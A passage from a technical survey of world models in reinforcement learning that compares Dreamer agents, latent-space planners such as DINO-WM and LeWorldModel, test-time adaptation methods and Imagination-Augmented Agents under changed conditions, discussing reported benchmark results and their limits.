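An agent's inferred state can contain information that is lost when the agent predicts ahead. Kwon and colleagues measured this with the obstacle probe in their simulated car, whose world model is an RSSM trained on 96,000 frames of expert driving. They collected 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, inferred the state at the moment of the encounter, and rolled the model forward using the car's planned actions.

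| State | Probe AUC | Difference in average probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 0.85 | 4.89 |
| Predicted, 1 step | 0.79 | 3.59 |
| Predicted, 5 steps | 0.77 | 3.01 |
| Predicted, 10 steps | 0.74 | 2.54 |
| Predicted, 15 steps | 0.71 | 2.11 |

The last column gives the difference in average score between scenes with obstacles and clear scenes. It fell by 57% over 15 steps, and almost half of that drop came at the first step. This is somewhat surprising, because an RSSM's KL losses compare states one step ahead. Hafner and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that one-step training does not guarantee good longer predictions, and proposed also comparing predictions made from several steps back. That might slow the later decline, but it wouldn't directly address the drop at the first step.

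Some of the decline may still be an artefact of training the probe only on inferred states, and a probe trained on predicted states would be a better test. The numbers also come from a single random seed.

Disagreement among the planner's prediction networks was close to chance as an obstacle detector after one step and no better after fifteen (AUC 0.51), so it gave the planner no warning that the obstacles were fading.

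With access to the obstacles' true coordinates, the car avoided all 28 obstacles in 11 episodes. The researchers then removed the six aids that used these coordinates and tested the car on one of the routes, where it avoided none of the nine obstacles. It still kept close to the centre of its lane, so it could still drive. They also changed the planner's scoring so that it ranked inferred states without obstacles above those with them. Avoidance stayed at 0%, which fits their explanation, because the planner scores predicted states, where the difference between having and not having an obstacle is weaker.

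However, lost information might not be the only cause. The six aids included automatic steering corrections and ready-made manoeuvres as well as information about the obstacles' positions. Because the researchers removed all six at once, we can't tell how the car would have done with those manoeuvres and only its camera. An AUC of 0.71 also means some information about the obstacles remained after 15 steps.

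Kwon and colleagues leave open whether DreamerV3 has the same problem. While driving, a Dreamer actor would have an advantage over this planner, because it would act on an inferred state that still contained the obstacle. But it would have learned to respond to obstacles from rollouts in which they faded, so it might have learned that they don't matter much. Running the same probe on a trained Dreamer agent and checking whether it avoids the obstacles would show how serious the problem is.

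### Dreamer 4 trains without touching the game

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaced the RSSM with two large transformers that have 2 billion parameters in total. One is a tokenizer, which compresses video frames into representations. The other is a dynamics model, which starts from random noise and produces the next frame's representation in four steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that this world model is more powerful than those of earlier Dreamers but slower to sample from.

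The change also alters the link between perception and imagination. The tokenizer is already fixed when the dynamics model starts to learn, as the image compressor was in the 2018 World Models agent. There is no representation loss, so the tokenizer isn't trained to drop what the dynamics model can't predict, and the dynamics model has to work with whatever the tokenizer keeps. The representation is therefore more likely to retain an unpredictable hand, but also an unpredictable television.

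The same small output network still picks actions from features that the dynamics transformer computes, whether the incoming representations come from real frames or from the model's own predictions. Task information can influence these features but can't flow back into the predicted frames, because the model might otherwise learn that being told to find a diamond makes diamonds appear.

Training has three phases:

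1. The tokenizer and then the dynamics model learn from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, 2,541 hours in all.
2. The model learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. This gives it a policy that imitates people.
3. The policy improves through reinforcement learning on rollouts that start from recorded situations. The transformer stays fixed, and only the small policy and value networks change.

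In the third phase, a penalty keeps the policy close to its imitation of human players. The penalty probably also limits model exploitation, because it discourages strange behaviour that earns reward only in imagination. While generating rollouts, Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to the earlier frames in the model's input, which makes the model less sensitive to its own small errors.

The agent never interacted with the game during training. Hafner and colleagues then tested it in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world, where it had to gather materials and make a series of tools before it could mine a diamond. People with experience of the game need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Comparisons with simpler agents show what each part of the method contributed:

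| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation with Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model | 76.7% | 22.5% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation with the world model's features | 89.4% | 27.8% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Full Dreamer 4, with imagined practice | 90.1% | 39.5% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Most of the gain on the stone pickaxe came from the world model's features, before any imagined practice. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the world model learned from all the recordings while the agent trained from scratch used only a relevant selection. Imagined practice mattered more for the harder items, raising the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cutting the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. On the easiest items it made almost no difference and sometimes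 lowered success very slightly.

No earlier agent had collected a diamond after learning only from recordings, but this one did so in only 0.7% of games. Faults in its world model may be part of the reason. The model can take into account only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes become unclear or change. Even so, a person playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model.

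Hafner and colleagues also varied the design of the world model. One important choice was to have the network predict the clean representation directly. Many diffusion-style models instead predict the direction from noise to clean data, which can introduce subtle errors that build up over a long rollout. On a measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones, the complete model scored 57, while a version that predicted the direction scored 124. The researchers did not test how much each design choice affected the agent's success in the game.

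### Dreamer 4 in unfamiliar parts of Minecraft

The new worlds in the diamond test came from the same generator as those in the recordings, so the test mainly concerns the model gap. A separate experiment tested the world model, though not the policy, in less familiar surroundings. Most of Minecraft takes place in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. Two other regions are very different: the Nether, full of lava and red blocks, and the End, with yellow blocks and black towers.

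Hafner and colleagues trained a model on videos from all three regions but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld videos. They then tested how well it predicted the effects of actions in the Nether and the End. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without any actions and 100% is a model trained with all of them, it scored 76% on one measure of image accuracy and 80% on another. The model had therefore learned something general about what the controls do and could apply it to scenes that looked quite different.

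The world model had already been trained on videos of those scenes, however. In an earlier experiment, a model trained only on the Overworld made poor predictions when it started from an image of the Nether. So the world model could combine familiar controls with familiar scenery in new ways, but it predicted poorly when the scenery was entirely new. For the block-pushing robot, this suggests that ordinary video of black tables could help the world model even if the robot had never pushed anything on one. The Minecraft experiments don't show whether a policy trained in that model would then succeed on a black table.

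### Adversarial images

An adversarial image contains small changes chosen to make a network fail. As a worst-case change in appearance, it can show how far an error spreads through a shared latent state. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four Dreamer-style agents on 20 simulated robot tasks. All four use an RSSM but train their representations differently.

Attacks on the value estimates, the latent state or the RSSM's predictions could do as much damage as attacks directly on the policy. Changes made early in an episode or frequently were especially harmful. One likely reason is that the memory carries an error from one step to the next, so the agent may still be acting on a false state after the images return to normal. Simple defences that preprocessed the images gave only limited protection when the attacker accounted for them.

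The results show that parts of an agent other than its policy also need testing. They don't show that sharing a latent state makes an agent more fragile, because the benchmark doesn't include an agent that keeps perception and imagination separate. An attacker with full access to a network can often defeat it whatever its design. An ordinary change, such as dimmer lighting, would probably do much less harm than changes chosen to cause failure.

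## Latent-space planners tested under changed conditions

DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel use a world model to plan whenever they act, rather than to train a policy as Dreamer does. They choose actions by measuring how far an imagined state lies from the encoding of a real goal image, so they depend on a shared representation. In tests with changed colours, sizes and shapes, even ordinary changes often made these planners fail.

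### Planning towards a goal image

A user sets the task with a picture of the desired result. For the block-pushing robot, this could be a photograph of the block on the painted square. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into latent states, z(0) and z(goal).
2. The planner proposes many sequences of H actions.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts a chain of latent states: ẑ(1) from z(0) and the first action, ẑ(2) from ẑ(1) and the second, and so on.
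4. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance ‖ẑ(H) − z(goal)‖², where lower is better.
5. The agent carries out part or all of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

A common search method for step 2 is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It tries random sequences, keeps the best few, draws new sequences near those, and repeats.

Step 4 subtracts a real latent state from an imagined one, so each number has to mean the same thing in both. Suppose the latent state is the block's position, and the world model's predictions are always 5 cm higher than the encoder's reading of the same scene. For a goal at 50 cm, the planner will choose a push that moves the imagined block to 50 cm, but the real block will stop at 45 cm. If imagined and real states had unrelated codes, the distance would be meaningless unless the designer trained a translation between the codes.

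All three agents train the predictor to output the encoding of the next real image, which puts imagined and real states in a common space. They obtain the encoder in different ways, as *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and keeps its weights fixed. PLDM and LeWorldModel train the encoder and predictor together, so prediction errors also shape the encoder, as in CRAR. Both therefore need a safeguard against giving every image the same encoding. PLDM adds several terms to its loss, including one that requires the action to be recoverable from two successive states. LeWorldModel adds only one, which pushes the latent states towards a bell-curve distribution.

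### Push-T with new colours, sizes and shapes

Maes and colleagues built a software platform for testing world models under controlled changes. Their main case study uses Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent, a round pusher, moves a T-shaped block across a plain canvas. A green T, called the anchor, is only a visual reference. Each test takes its start and goal from the same recording, 25 steps apart, so the goal is always reachable. The agent has 50 steps to reach the goal and carries out each 25-step plan in full, so it can plan only twice.

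The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Test | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings, nothing changed | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| Random recordings, nothing changed | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Agent colour | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Block colour | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Anchor colour | 14.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Canvas colour | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Agent size | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Block size | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
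| Agent shape | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Block shape | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The first two rows differ because their starts and goals come from different sources. The models learned from expert recordings, and a pusher that moves at random leaves the block in arrangements that an expert seldom produces. Every test with a changed colour, size or shape used random recordings, so LeWorldModel's 12.0% should be compared with 50.8%, not 94%.

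The largest drops are too big to be chance. Smaller differences are less reliable. The even percentages suggest that each figure comes from 50 attempts, and if so, a score of 12% is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 24%. The anchor plays no part in the task, yet recolouring it cut LeWorldModel's success to 14.0%. LeWorldModel also coped better with green backgrounds than with red, blue or purple ones, perhaps because the anchor had made green familiar.

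PLDM did as well with a new agent shape as with the old one, but a new agent size cut its success rate to 18.0%. The paper doesn't explain the drop. DINO-WM's success rate barely fell when the agent, block or anchor changed colour. Its general-purpose encoder might be the reason, but it already failed four times in five without these changes, so its success rate had little room to fall.

### Accurate predictions and failed plans

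Maes and colleagues tested whether failed plans had larger prediction errors than successful ones in LeWorldModel and PLDM. They used 256 trajectories in each of four settings, which ranged from expert training data to random recordings with every feature changed at once. Errors grew as conditions became less familiar, but within each setting, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Chen and colleagues had also found that ordinary prediction error was a relatively poor guide to planning success.

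One likely reason is that a planner only needs to rank actions correctly. An error that adds the same amount to every plan's score doesn't affect which plan is chosen, but even a tiny error can change the choice if it reverses the order of the best two.

The error measure also hides some encoder mistakes, because it compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the next image, and both depend on the same encoder. Suppose that on a black table the encoder places every block 10 cm too low. A push that moves a block from 20 to 30 cm is then encoded as a move from 10 to 20 cm. If the model predicts 20 cm, its measured error is zero, even though the block is at 30 cm.

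### A wrong starting point

The most direct explanation for the Push-T failures is that the encoder maps the changed image to the wrong latent state. Every imagined future would then start from that state, so searching over more plans would not help.

Whether this ruins the plan depends on how the encoder reads the goal image. Suppose the block is at 30 cm, the goal is at 50 cm, and the model predicts pushes perfectly:

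| Encoder's mistake | Block's apparent position | Goal's apparent position | Planned push | Block's final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 cm | 50 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| Both read 10 cm too low | 20 cm | 40 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| Only the block read 10 cm too low | 20 cm | 50 cm | 30 cm | 60 cm |

In the second case, the two mistakes cancel. The third case could arise if somebody photographed the goal before painting the table, or if glare affected only part of the table. Planning again wouldn't correct the error, because the encoder would encode the block's new position as 50 cm and the planner would stop.

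The colour tests support part of this explanation. A new colour doesn't change the physics, so the harm must come from the changed image. The encoder might record the wrong position for the block, or it might record the right position in an unfamiliar form that the predictor can't process. Maes and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. Researchers could do so by using a simulator to draw the same scene in the original colours, giving the predictor the latent state from that image, and checking whether its rollouts recover. Changes of size and shape are harder to interpret because they also alter how the pusher and block make contact.

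### Encoder, dynamics or decoder

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) tried to locate such failures within a world model. Their 350-million-parameter model largely follows Dreamer 4, with a tokenizer (an encoder and decoder) and a separate dynamics network. They trained it on 200 simulated tasks and held out ten more.

Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of failure. In perceptual hallucination, the tokenizer changes the scene before any prediction is made. For example, it might redraw an unfamiliar maze with the agent and goal in the right positions but the walls of a maze from the training data. In action-marginalized hallucination, the dynamics network's predictions depend little on the action. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling the actions and checking whether the prediction error rises. In scene-diverging hallucination, errors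 build up over a rollout until something impossible happens, such as a ball reappearing in play after a goal.

They then retrained parts of the model on 50 episodes of random actions from each held-out task. They measured image accuracy in decibels, where higher is better, and compared rollouts with a baseline that repeats the last real frame. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

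| Parts retrained | Accuracy of reconstructed images | Rollout accuracy relative to a repeated frame | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Dynamics | 17.2 | −11.3 | not reported |
| Tokenizer and dynamics | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |

Retraining the dynamics alone barely helped, which suggests that a later network can't easily repair bad perception. However, the result doesn't show whether the encoder or the decoder was at fault. The latent state could have recorded the maze correctly, and the picture could still have been bad because the decoder had never learned to draw those walls. Planners like LeWorldModel don't use a decoder to choose actions, so a decoder fault wouldn't affect them.

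The planning scores give some reason to suspect that the decoder caused the poor images. Before retraining, the model's images were very poor, yet planning with it worked more than twice as well as random actions. Retraining on random actions greatly improved the images, but the planning score fell slightly. That decline may be noise, since each score averages only three episodes per task. Retraining on episodes from experts or human players instead raised the planning score to 0.362.

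Hansen and Wang argue that all three failures come mainly from gaps in the training data. They compute one of their warning signals by decoding a predicted latent state, encoding the resulting image again, and measuring how much the state has changed. This signal and two others tracked rollout quality closely, with rank correlations of about −0.8. When they used the first signal to choose which episodes to collect, planning reached 0.325 without any expert data. Data coverage could also explain the Push-T results, since those planners had trained on scenes with one set of colours. DINO-WM was not robust despite DINOv2's broad training, perhaps because its predictor had learned only from Push-T.

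### Training on the states that planning reaches

A planner can also fail when nothing in the environment has changed, because it searches for actions that score well in the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* studies gradient-based planning, a faster alternative to CEM. This method calculates how a small change in each action would alter the final distance to the goal, then adjusts all the actions to reduce that distance. The paper compares the imagined distance at the end of a plan with the distance the agent would really reach. In a maze task, the difference grew as gradient-based planning continued, while CEM showed almost none. This is model exploitation, as in the VizDoom experiment, but during planning instead of training.

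The paper tests two ways of retraining DINO-WM's predictor. The first, Online World Modeling, carries out the planner's actions in a simulator and trains on the resulting states, whereas hallucinated replay feeds the model its own predicted states. The second, Adversarial World Modeling, needs no simulator because it perturbs recorded states and actions to make them harder to predict from.

Success rates over 50 trajectories, in per cent, were:

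| Task | Gradient planning, original model | Gradient planning, planner's states added | Gradient planning, perturbed states added | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Training on the planner's own states helped only in PointMaze, which is surprising if the main problem is that planning reaches unfamiliar states. Adversarial training on perturbed states helped in every task, and gradient-based planning then matched or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time. The paper's explanation is that without adversarial training, small changes in the actions made the imagined distance rise and fall erratically, so the planner got stuck at false low points. Adversarial training smoothed out these fluctuations.

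These tests kept the appearance and physics the same, so they concern the model gap. A new table colour might move the latent state much further than the training perturbations did. Larger perturbations may not solve this, since very large ones reduced success in the Wall task.

### Adapting the world model during use

A planner can also correct its model after the environment has changed. In *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), the agent carries out the first part of its plan and compares the latent state it predicted with the encoding of the new image. It then takes one training step to reduce the prediction error on its five most recent transitions, and plans again. By default, it updates only the last layers of the encoder and predictor, and it returns to the original weights for each new episode. The method needs no rewards or demonstrations.

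The benefit of adaptation varied with the kind of change. In a maze where the agent steers by applying forces, the unadapted planner with CEM succeeded 84.0% of the time under normal physics, 82.0% when the moving object had a fifth of its usual mass, and 76.0% when damping was 20 times stronger. Adaptation raised the last two rates to 86.7% and 78.7%. The unadapted model may have worked well under these changes because it receives three past frames, which show how fast the object is moving.

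In new maze layouts, which were harder, success rose from 49.3% to 55.3% with the default updates, and to 70.7% when the agent adapted the predictor's first layer instead of its last. In a version of Push-T with unfamiliar block shapes, a model trained on four shapes improved from 36% to 52%. Adaptation also helped with blurred, noisy and dark images, but much less when the block or anchor turned red. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model relies on colour to distinguish the block from the anchor.

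They also tested which parts of the model needed to change. Adapting the predictor alone worked about as well as adapting the encoder too for new shapes, but less well for visual changes, which fits the idea that the model misread the image. When they decoded the model's imagined states, a red block could appear grey and an unfamiliar shape could look like a familiar one. These decoded images are weaker evidence because the decoder was trained only on the original objects.

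AdaJEPA learns only from actions it has tried. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that pushing the block from the left won't move it. The planner will avoid that push, and the model will never see the result that would correct it. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this with OpTTA, which trains on

prediction error + α · average imagined distance to the goal.

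The second term covers the plans the planner has just considered. Training holds their actions fixed and changes the model to predict that the plans will end nearer the goal. This makes the model optimistic. If the optimism is justified, the agent reaches the goal. Otherwise, its next observation helps correct the model. The weight α grows during an episode, so early updates rely mostly on observed transitions.

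Mete and colleagues compared both methods with an unadapted planner. The figures below are percentage success rates on Push-T when only the predictor adapted. The world model had extra training to straighten its latent trajectories.

| Condition | Unadapted | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 68.4 | 81.6 | 91.6 |
| Objects recoloured | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Images corrupted (blur, noise, darkness and others) | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |

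OpTTA did best in every row, but it already had much of its advantage under unchanged conditions. Recolouring lowered success by 30.3 percentage points for the unadapted planner, 40.8 for AdaJEPA and 36.4 for OpTTA. By Kirk and colleagues' measure, adaptation therefore widened the generalisation gap for new colours, even though it raised success on the recoloured scenes. For corrupted images, OpTTA narrowed the gap slightly, from 20.6 points to 17.6.

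Optimism itself seems to explain OpTTA's advantage over AdaJEPA. In one test with darkened images, reversing the sign of the second term made the model pessimistic and cut the success rate to 32.7%, below AdaJEPA's 44.7%. OpTTA succeeded at least 76% of the time at every positive strength tested. It also solved more tasks than AdaJEPA even though it did not consistently predict its own transitions better.

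The recolouring results are hard to explain only by the encoder losing or misplacing objects. OpTTA reached a success rate of 55.2% when it adapted only the predictor and 54.9% when it also adapted the encoder. The predictor receives only the encoder's output, so the encoder must have kept much of the information needed for planning, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. But adapting the encoder raised AdaJEPA's success rate from 40.8% to 44.5%, and neither method came close to its success rate with the original colours, so some information may also have been lost.

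Adaptation can also make performance worse. In TwoRoom, a simple navigation task, corrupted images reduced LeWorldModel's success rate to 61.0%, and both adaptation methods lowered it further, to about 57%. The reason is unknown.

On Push-T, corrupting the images lowered LeWorldModel's score from 80.0% to 58.5% in this study, a smaller drop than visual changes caused in the *stable-worldmodel* tests. The kinds of change were different, and the planner in this study also took a new image every five steps instead of every 25 and could plan up to 30 times. With frequent images, a planner can correct an error in a predicted movement, but not a mistake that the encoder repeats in every image.

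### Keeping plans in familiar territory

A planner can also avoid plans that its world model is unlikely to predict well. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a novelty detector to DINO-WM. The detector is a variational autoencoder that learns from the latent states of the world model's training images. It rebuilds familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error serves as a measure of novelty. The planner then minimises

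distance to the goal + w · (sum of the novelty of all predicted states).

The detector doesn't reject any plan outright. Suppose plan A ends at a distance of 2 from the goal and has a total novelty of 8, while plan B ends at a distance of 3 and has a total novelty of 1. With w = 0.25, A scores 4 and B scores 3.25, so the planner chooses B, the safer plan.

The tests used a simulated robot arm that moved rope, cloth or a pile of small particles. Jing and Boularias deliberately kept the training data scarce, with as few as 100 recorded trajectories for the particles and cloth. They measured how far the final arrangement was from the goal, so lower is better:

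| Material | DINO-WM | With novelty penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.362 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 5.372 |

The improvements for rope and cloth are large, but each figure is an average over only five scenes. The table also reports only the best of four penalty weights for each material, chosen using the same results, which probably overstates the gains. With a weight of 0.125, performance on the particle task was slightly worse than with no penalty.

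Jing and Boularias trained and tested their method in the same environment, and the penalty might do little if conditions change at deployment. If somebody paints the table black, every plan starts from an unfamiliar state. If this added 10 to the novelty of both plans in the example, their scores would rise to 6.5 and 5.75, and the planner would still choose B, even if both predictions were wrong. The detector might be more useful as an alarm. Running it on the real camera image before planning could trigger the robot to stop and collect new data, but Jing and Boularias did not test this.

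## Imagination-Augmented Agents: a separate path for imagined futures

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière et al., 2017) introduced the Imagination-Augmented Agent (I2A), which processes real observations and imagined rollouts in separate networks. The rollouts are only one input to the policy, and the agent learns how much to rely on them. Latent-space planners such as LeWorldModel instead carry out the plan whose imagined final state is closest to the goal, so a wrong prediction can directly decide what they do.

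### Two paths into one policy

I2A goes through these steps for every decision:

1. Starting from the current image, the world model produces one rollout for each possible action. The rollout begins with that action, and a small network called the rollout policy chooses the later ones.
2. An image network processes each predicted frame. A recurrent network then combines the frames and predicted rewards of each rollout into a summary, working backwards from the last frame.
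3. Another image network, with the same structure but its own weights, processes the real image.
4. The final layers receive the features of the real image and all the summaries, and output the action probabilities and a value estimate.

Weber and colleagues first trained the world model on games played by a partly trained agent, then froze it. The rest of I2A learned from real rewards. Unlike Dreamer, I2A never practises in imagination, so an error in a rollout matters only if it changes a real action. The real reward then helps correct how the agent uses rollouts. If the world model always places the block 5 cm too far along, I2A can learn to allow for the error. If the rollouts are useless, it can learn to ignore them and act on the real image alone.

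The separation isn't complete, because the rollout policy processes both real and imagined images. This small network learns to imitate the full agent's choices on real images, then chooses actions from imagined ones.

### Results in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Weber and colleagues trained their agents on randomly generated levels with four boxes:

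| Agent | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Standard agent, without imagination | under 60% |
| Larger standard agent | 70% |
| I2A, five-step rollouts | 85% |
| I2A, fifteen-step rollouts | above 90% |

The best agents needed about 50 steps to solve a level, so even five imagined steps cover only a small part of a solution. But they are enough to show, for example, that a push will jam a box against a wall.

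The larger standard agent had slightly more parameters than I2A, so size doesn't explain the difference. Another control kept I2A's structure but replaced the world model with one that returned the current image. This "copy-model" agent did far worse than I2A, which shows that the second path helped because of the predictions it carried.

The same control gave a more mixed result in MiniPacman, a maze game with five tasks that have the same rules but reward different events. On the regular task, the copy-model agent scored 919, I2A 859 and the standard agent 192, so I2A's gain over the standard agent there came from the extra layers and computation. On a task that rewarded hunting ghosts, they scored 33, 334 and −35 respectively. One world model served all five tasks, which supports the idea that a model can stay useful when the reward changes. But Weber and colleagues trained a new agent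 for each task, so no trained agent was tested on an unfamiliar task.

### A deliberately poor world model

Weber and colleagues also gave I2A a smaller, less accurate world model for Sokoban. As its rollouts went on, objects disappeared or appeared twice. I2A performed about as well with this model as with the accurate one, and its final performance was slightly better. The researchers suspected that the improvement was luck, though the noise might also have had a regularising effect.

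They compared I2A with a planner that trusted its rollouts. The planner gave each action the score

Σ γᵗ·r(t) + V(x(T)),

which adds up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the last imagined state, and it preferred actions with high scores. With the accurate model, the planner did about as well as the standard agent. With the poor model, its performance collapsed. Each planner result comes from a single run, but the collapse was large.

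This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate encoding. The planner had no direct path from the real image to the action, and it used a fixed formula, whereas I2A learned to interpret rollouts. Either difference could have caused the collapse. The direct path probably doesn't fully explain I2A's success with the poor model, because an agent that relied on it alone should have done no better than the standard agent. I2A did much better, so it must have extracted something useful from the bad rollouts, probably from their first few steps.

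Researchers could test separate encoding by making I2A's two image networks share their weights and changing nothing else. This would be easy because the networks have the same structure, but Weber and colleagues did not report such a version.

### More boxes than in training

Weber and colleagues then tested the agents they had trained on four boxes with between one and seven. The figures are percentages of levels solved:

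| Boxes | I2A | Standard agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 97 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 97 | 87 | 10 |
| 3 | 92 | 72 | 20 |
| 4 (as in training) | 87 | 60 | 27 |
| 5 | 77 | 47 | 30 |
| 6 | 66 | 32 | 34 |
| 7 | 53 | 23 | 30 |

This is a deployment shift, because the number of boxes changes between training and deployment but stays fixed within each level. It is closest to a task shift, since the boxes look and move as before but the agent has to deal with more of them. The shift is a fairly mild test of the world model, which predicts each part of the image mostly from what is nearby, so an extra box elsewhere on the grid should hardly affect its predictions.

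I2A solved more levels than the standard agent at every number of boxes, but it isn't clear that adding boxes hurt its performance less. From four boxes to seven, I2A's success rate fell by 34 percentage points and the standard agent's by 37. I2A kept 61% of its original success rate, against 38% for the standard agent, but its odds of solving a level fell by a factor of 5.9, against 5.0 for the standard agent. Levels with more boxes are also inherently harder, so even an agent trained on seven boxes would probably solve fewer of them.

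The test can't show whether separate paths helped, because the standard agent had no imagination. A fair comparison would test an I2A with shared image networks on the same levels.

Later results suggest that an agent can handle extra boxes without imagined frames or a second path. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several agents on four-box levels for a billion steps. I2A with fifteen-step rollouts solved 84% of test levels, an ordinary convolutional network solved 92%, and a deeper one solved 96%. Their own agent, DRC, which has no world model but passes each image through a stack of memory modules several times before acting, solved 99%. Guez and colleagues attribute I2A's lower score partly to differences in training, such as the fact that its world model was still learning alongside the agent.

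With seven boxes, DRC lost only 3.5 percentage points, while a smaller version lost 18.5. DRC may still plan in some sense. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives examples of a DRC agent, also trained on four boxes, forming internal plans that connect boxes to targets in levels with five or six boxes. If these plans explain its success, the agent that coped best with extra boxes was planning in the same memory it used for real images.

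### Direct comparisons of shared and separate representations

Recent experiments have varied the sharing more directly, though not in I2A itself. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, introduced DWELL, an agent built on a pretrained model of images and text. As in Dreamer, DWELL's policy trains on predicted latent states and acts on inferred ones. For comparison, the researchers built a version in which the world model and policy had different latent spaces, and a small learned network translated between them. The figures are success rates:

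| Task | Shared latent space | Separate spaces with translation |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, one box | 53% | 38% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 51% | 42% |
| Navigation | 39% | 31% |

The shared version did better on all three tasks, but each figure averages only three training runs, and the separate version's Sokoban results had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The result is also compatible with I2A's design, because the two agents learn differently. DWELL learns its behaviour in imagination, so a translation error can make it learn the wrong response to a real state. I2A learns from real rewards, so it can adjust to a rollout summary in any consistent encoding.

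Sharing can also help when the predicted future serves mainly as a training target. In *JEPA Policy*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained robots to imitate demonstrations while predicting the features of the camera image 0.2 seconds later. Average success over nine simulated tasks was 83.0% when one transformer handled both actions and predicted features, 76.3% with two separate branches, and 77.6% when the branches could exchange information. A policy that predicted only actions reached 77.4%, so future prediction helped only when it shared the network that produced the actions. The separate versions had more parameters, so the shared version's advantage did not come from size.

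Whether shared or separate decoders work better can depend on the size of the model. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) compares using one decoder for both inferred and rollout states to using a separate decoder for each. Separate decoders did worse in seven of ten configurations, despite having about 26% more parameters. But with a large latent state and a very simple decoder, separate decoders raised a measure of long-range prediction from 0.43 to 0.90. A simple decoder may lack the capacity to decode both accurate and drifted states.

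These three comparisons favour sharing overall, but none tested the agents under a deployment shift.

### Rejecting impossible targets

I2A learns to discount bad rollouts only through their effect on reward. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network specifically to recognise predictions that can't come true, and added it to several existing agents. The network evaluates targets, which are the future states that an agent imagines or sets as subgoals.

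Some targets can't occur in the environment, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others are real states that the agent can no longer reach. In one test game, the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can't put either down. Once it has the sword, it can't reach any state without the sword, including any it visited earlier.

The evaluator estimates D(s, g), the number of steps from state s to target g. After each real step to a new state s′, it applies

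D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where D(s′, g) is zero if s′ matches the target and infinite if the episode has ended without reaching it. For an impossible target, the estimate keeps growing because no step ever reaches zero. The evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps, so the same network can judge whether a target is reachable in one step or within ten. A Dyna agent with one-step predictions would reject an imagined next state if the probability of reaching it in one step were very low.

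An evaluator trained only on targets the agent reached would have no examples of impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also trained it on targets the agent imagined and on states from other episodes. Using imagined targets resembles Talvitie's hallucinated replay, which also exposes a network to imagined states during training.

They tested the method on two agents that plan with subgoals, Skipper and LEAP. The agents trained on 50 layouts with a fixed density of deadly lava squares, then faced new layouts with less or more lava. With the evaluator, both agents pursued fewer impossible subgoals and succeeded more often on the new layouts. This is evidence that the evaluator helps under a deployment shift, but success also rose on the training layouts, so part of the gain was a general improvement. The experiments only compare agents with and without the evaluator, so they don't show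 whether it should have its own encoder.

The evaluator also improved a Dyna agent by blocking updates towards impossible next states, which addresses the problem Jafferjee and colleagues had identified. Zhao and colleagues also built a version for Dreamer, but lacked the computing power to test it fully. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a mistaken evaluator can still favour impossible targets.

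### Doubt without a second network

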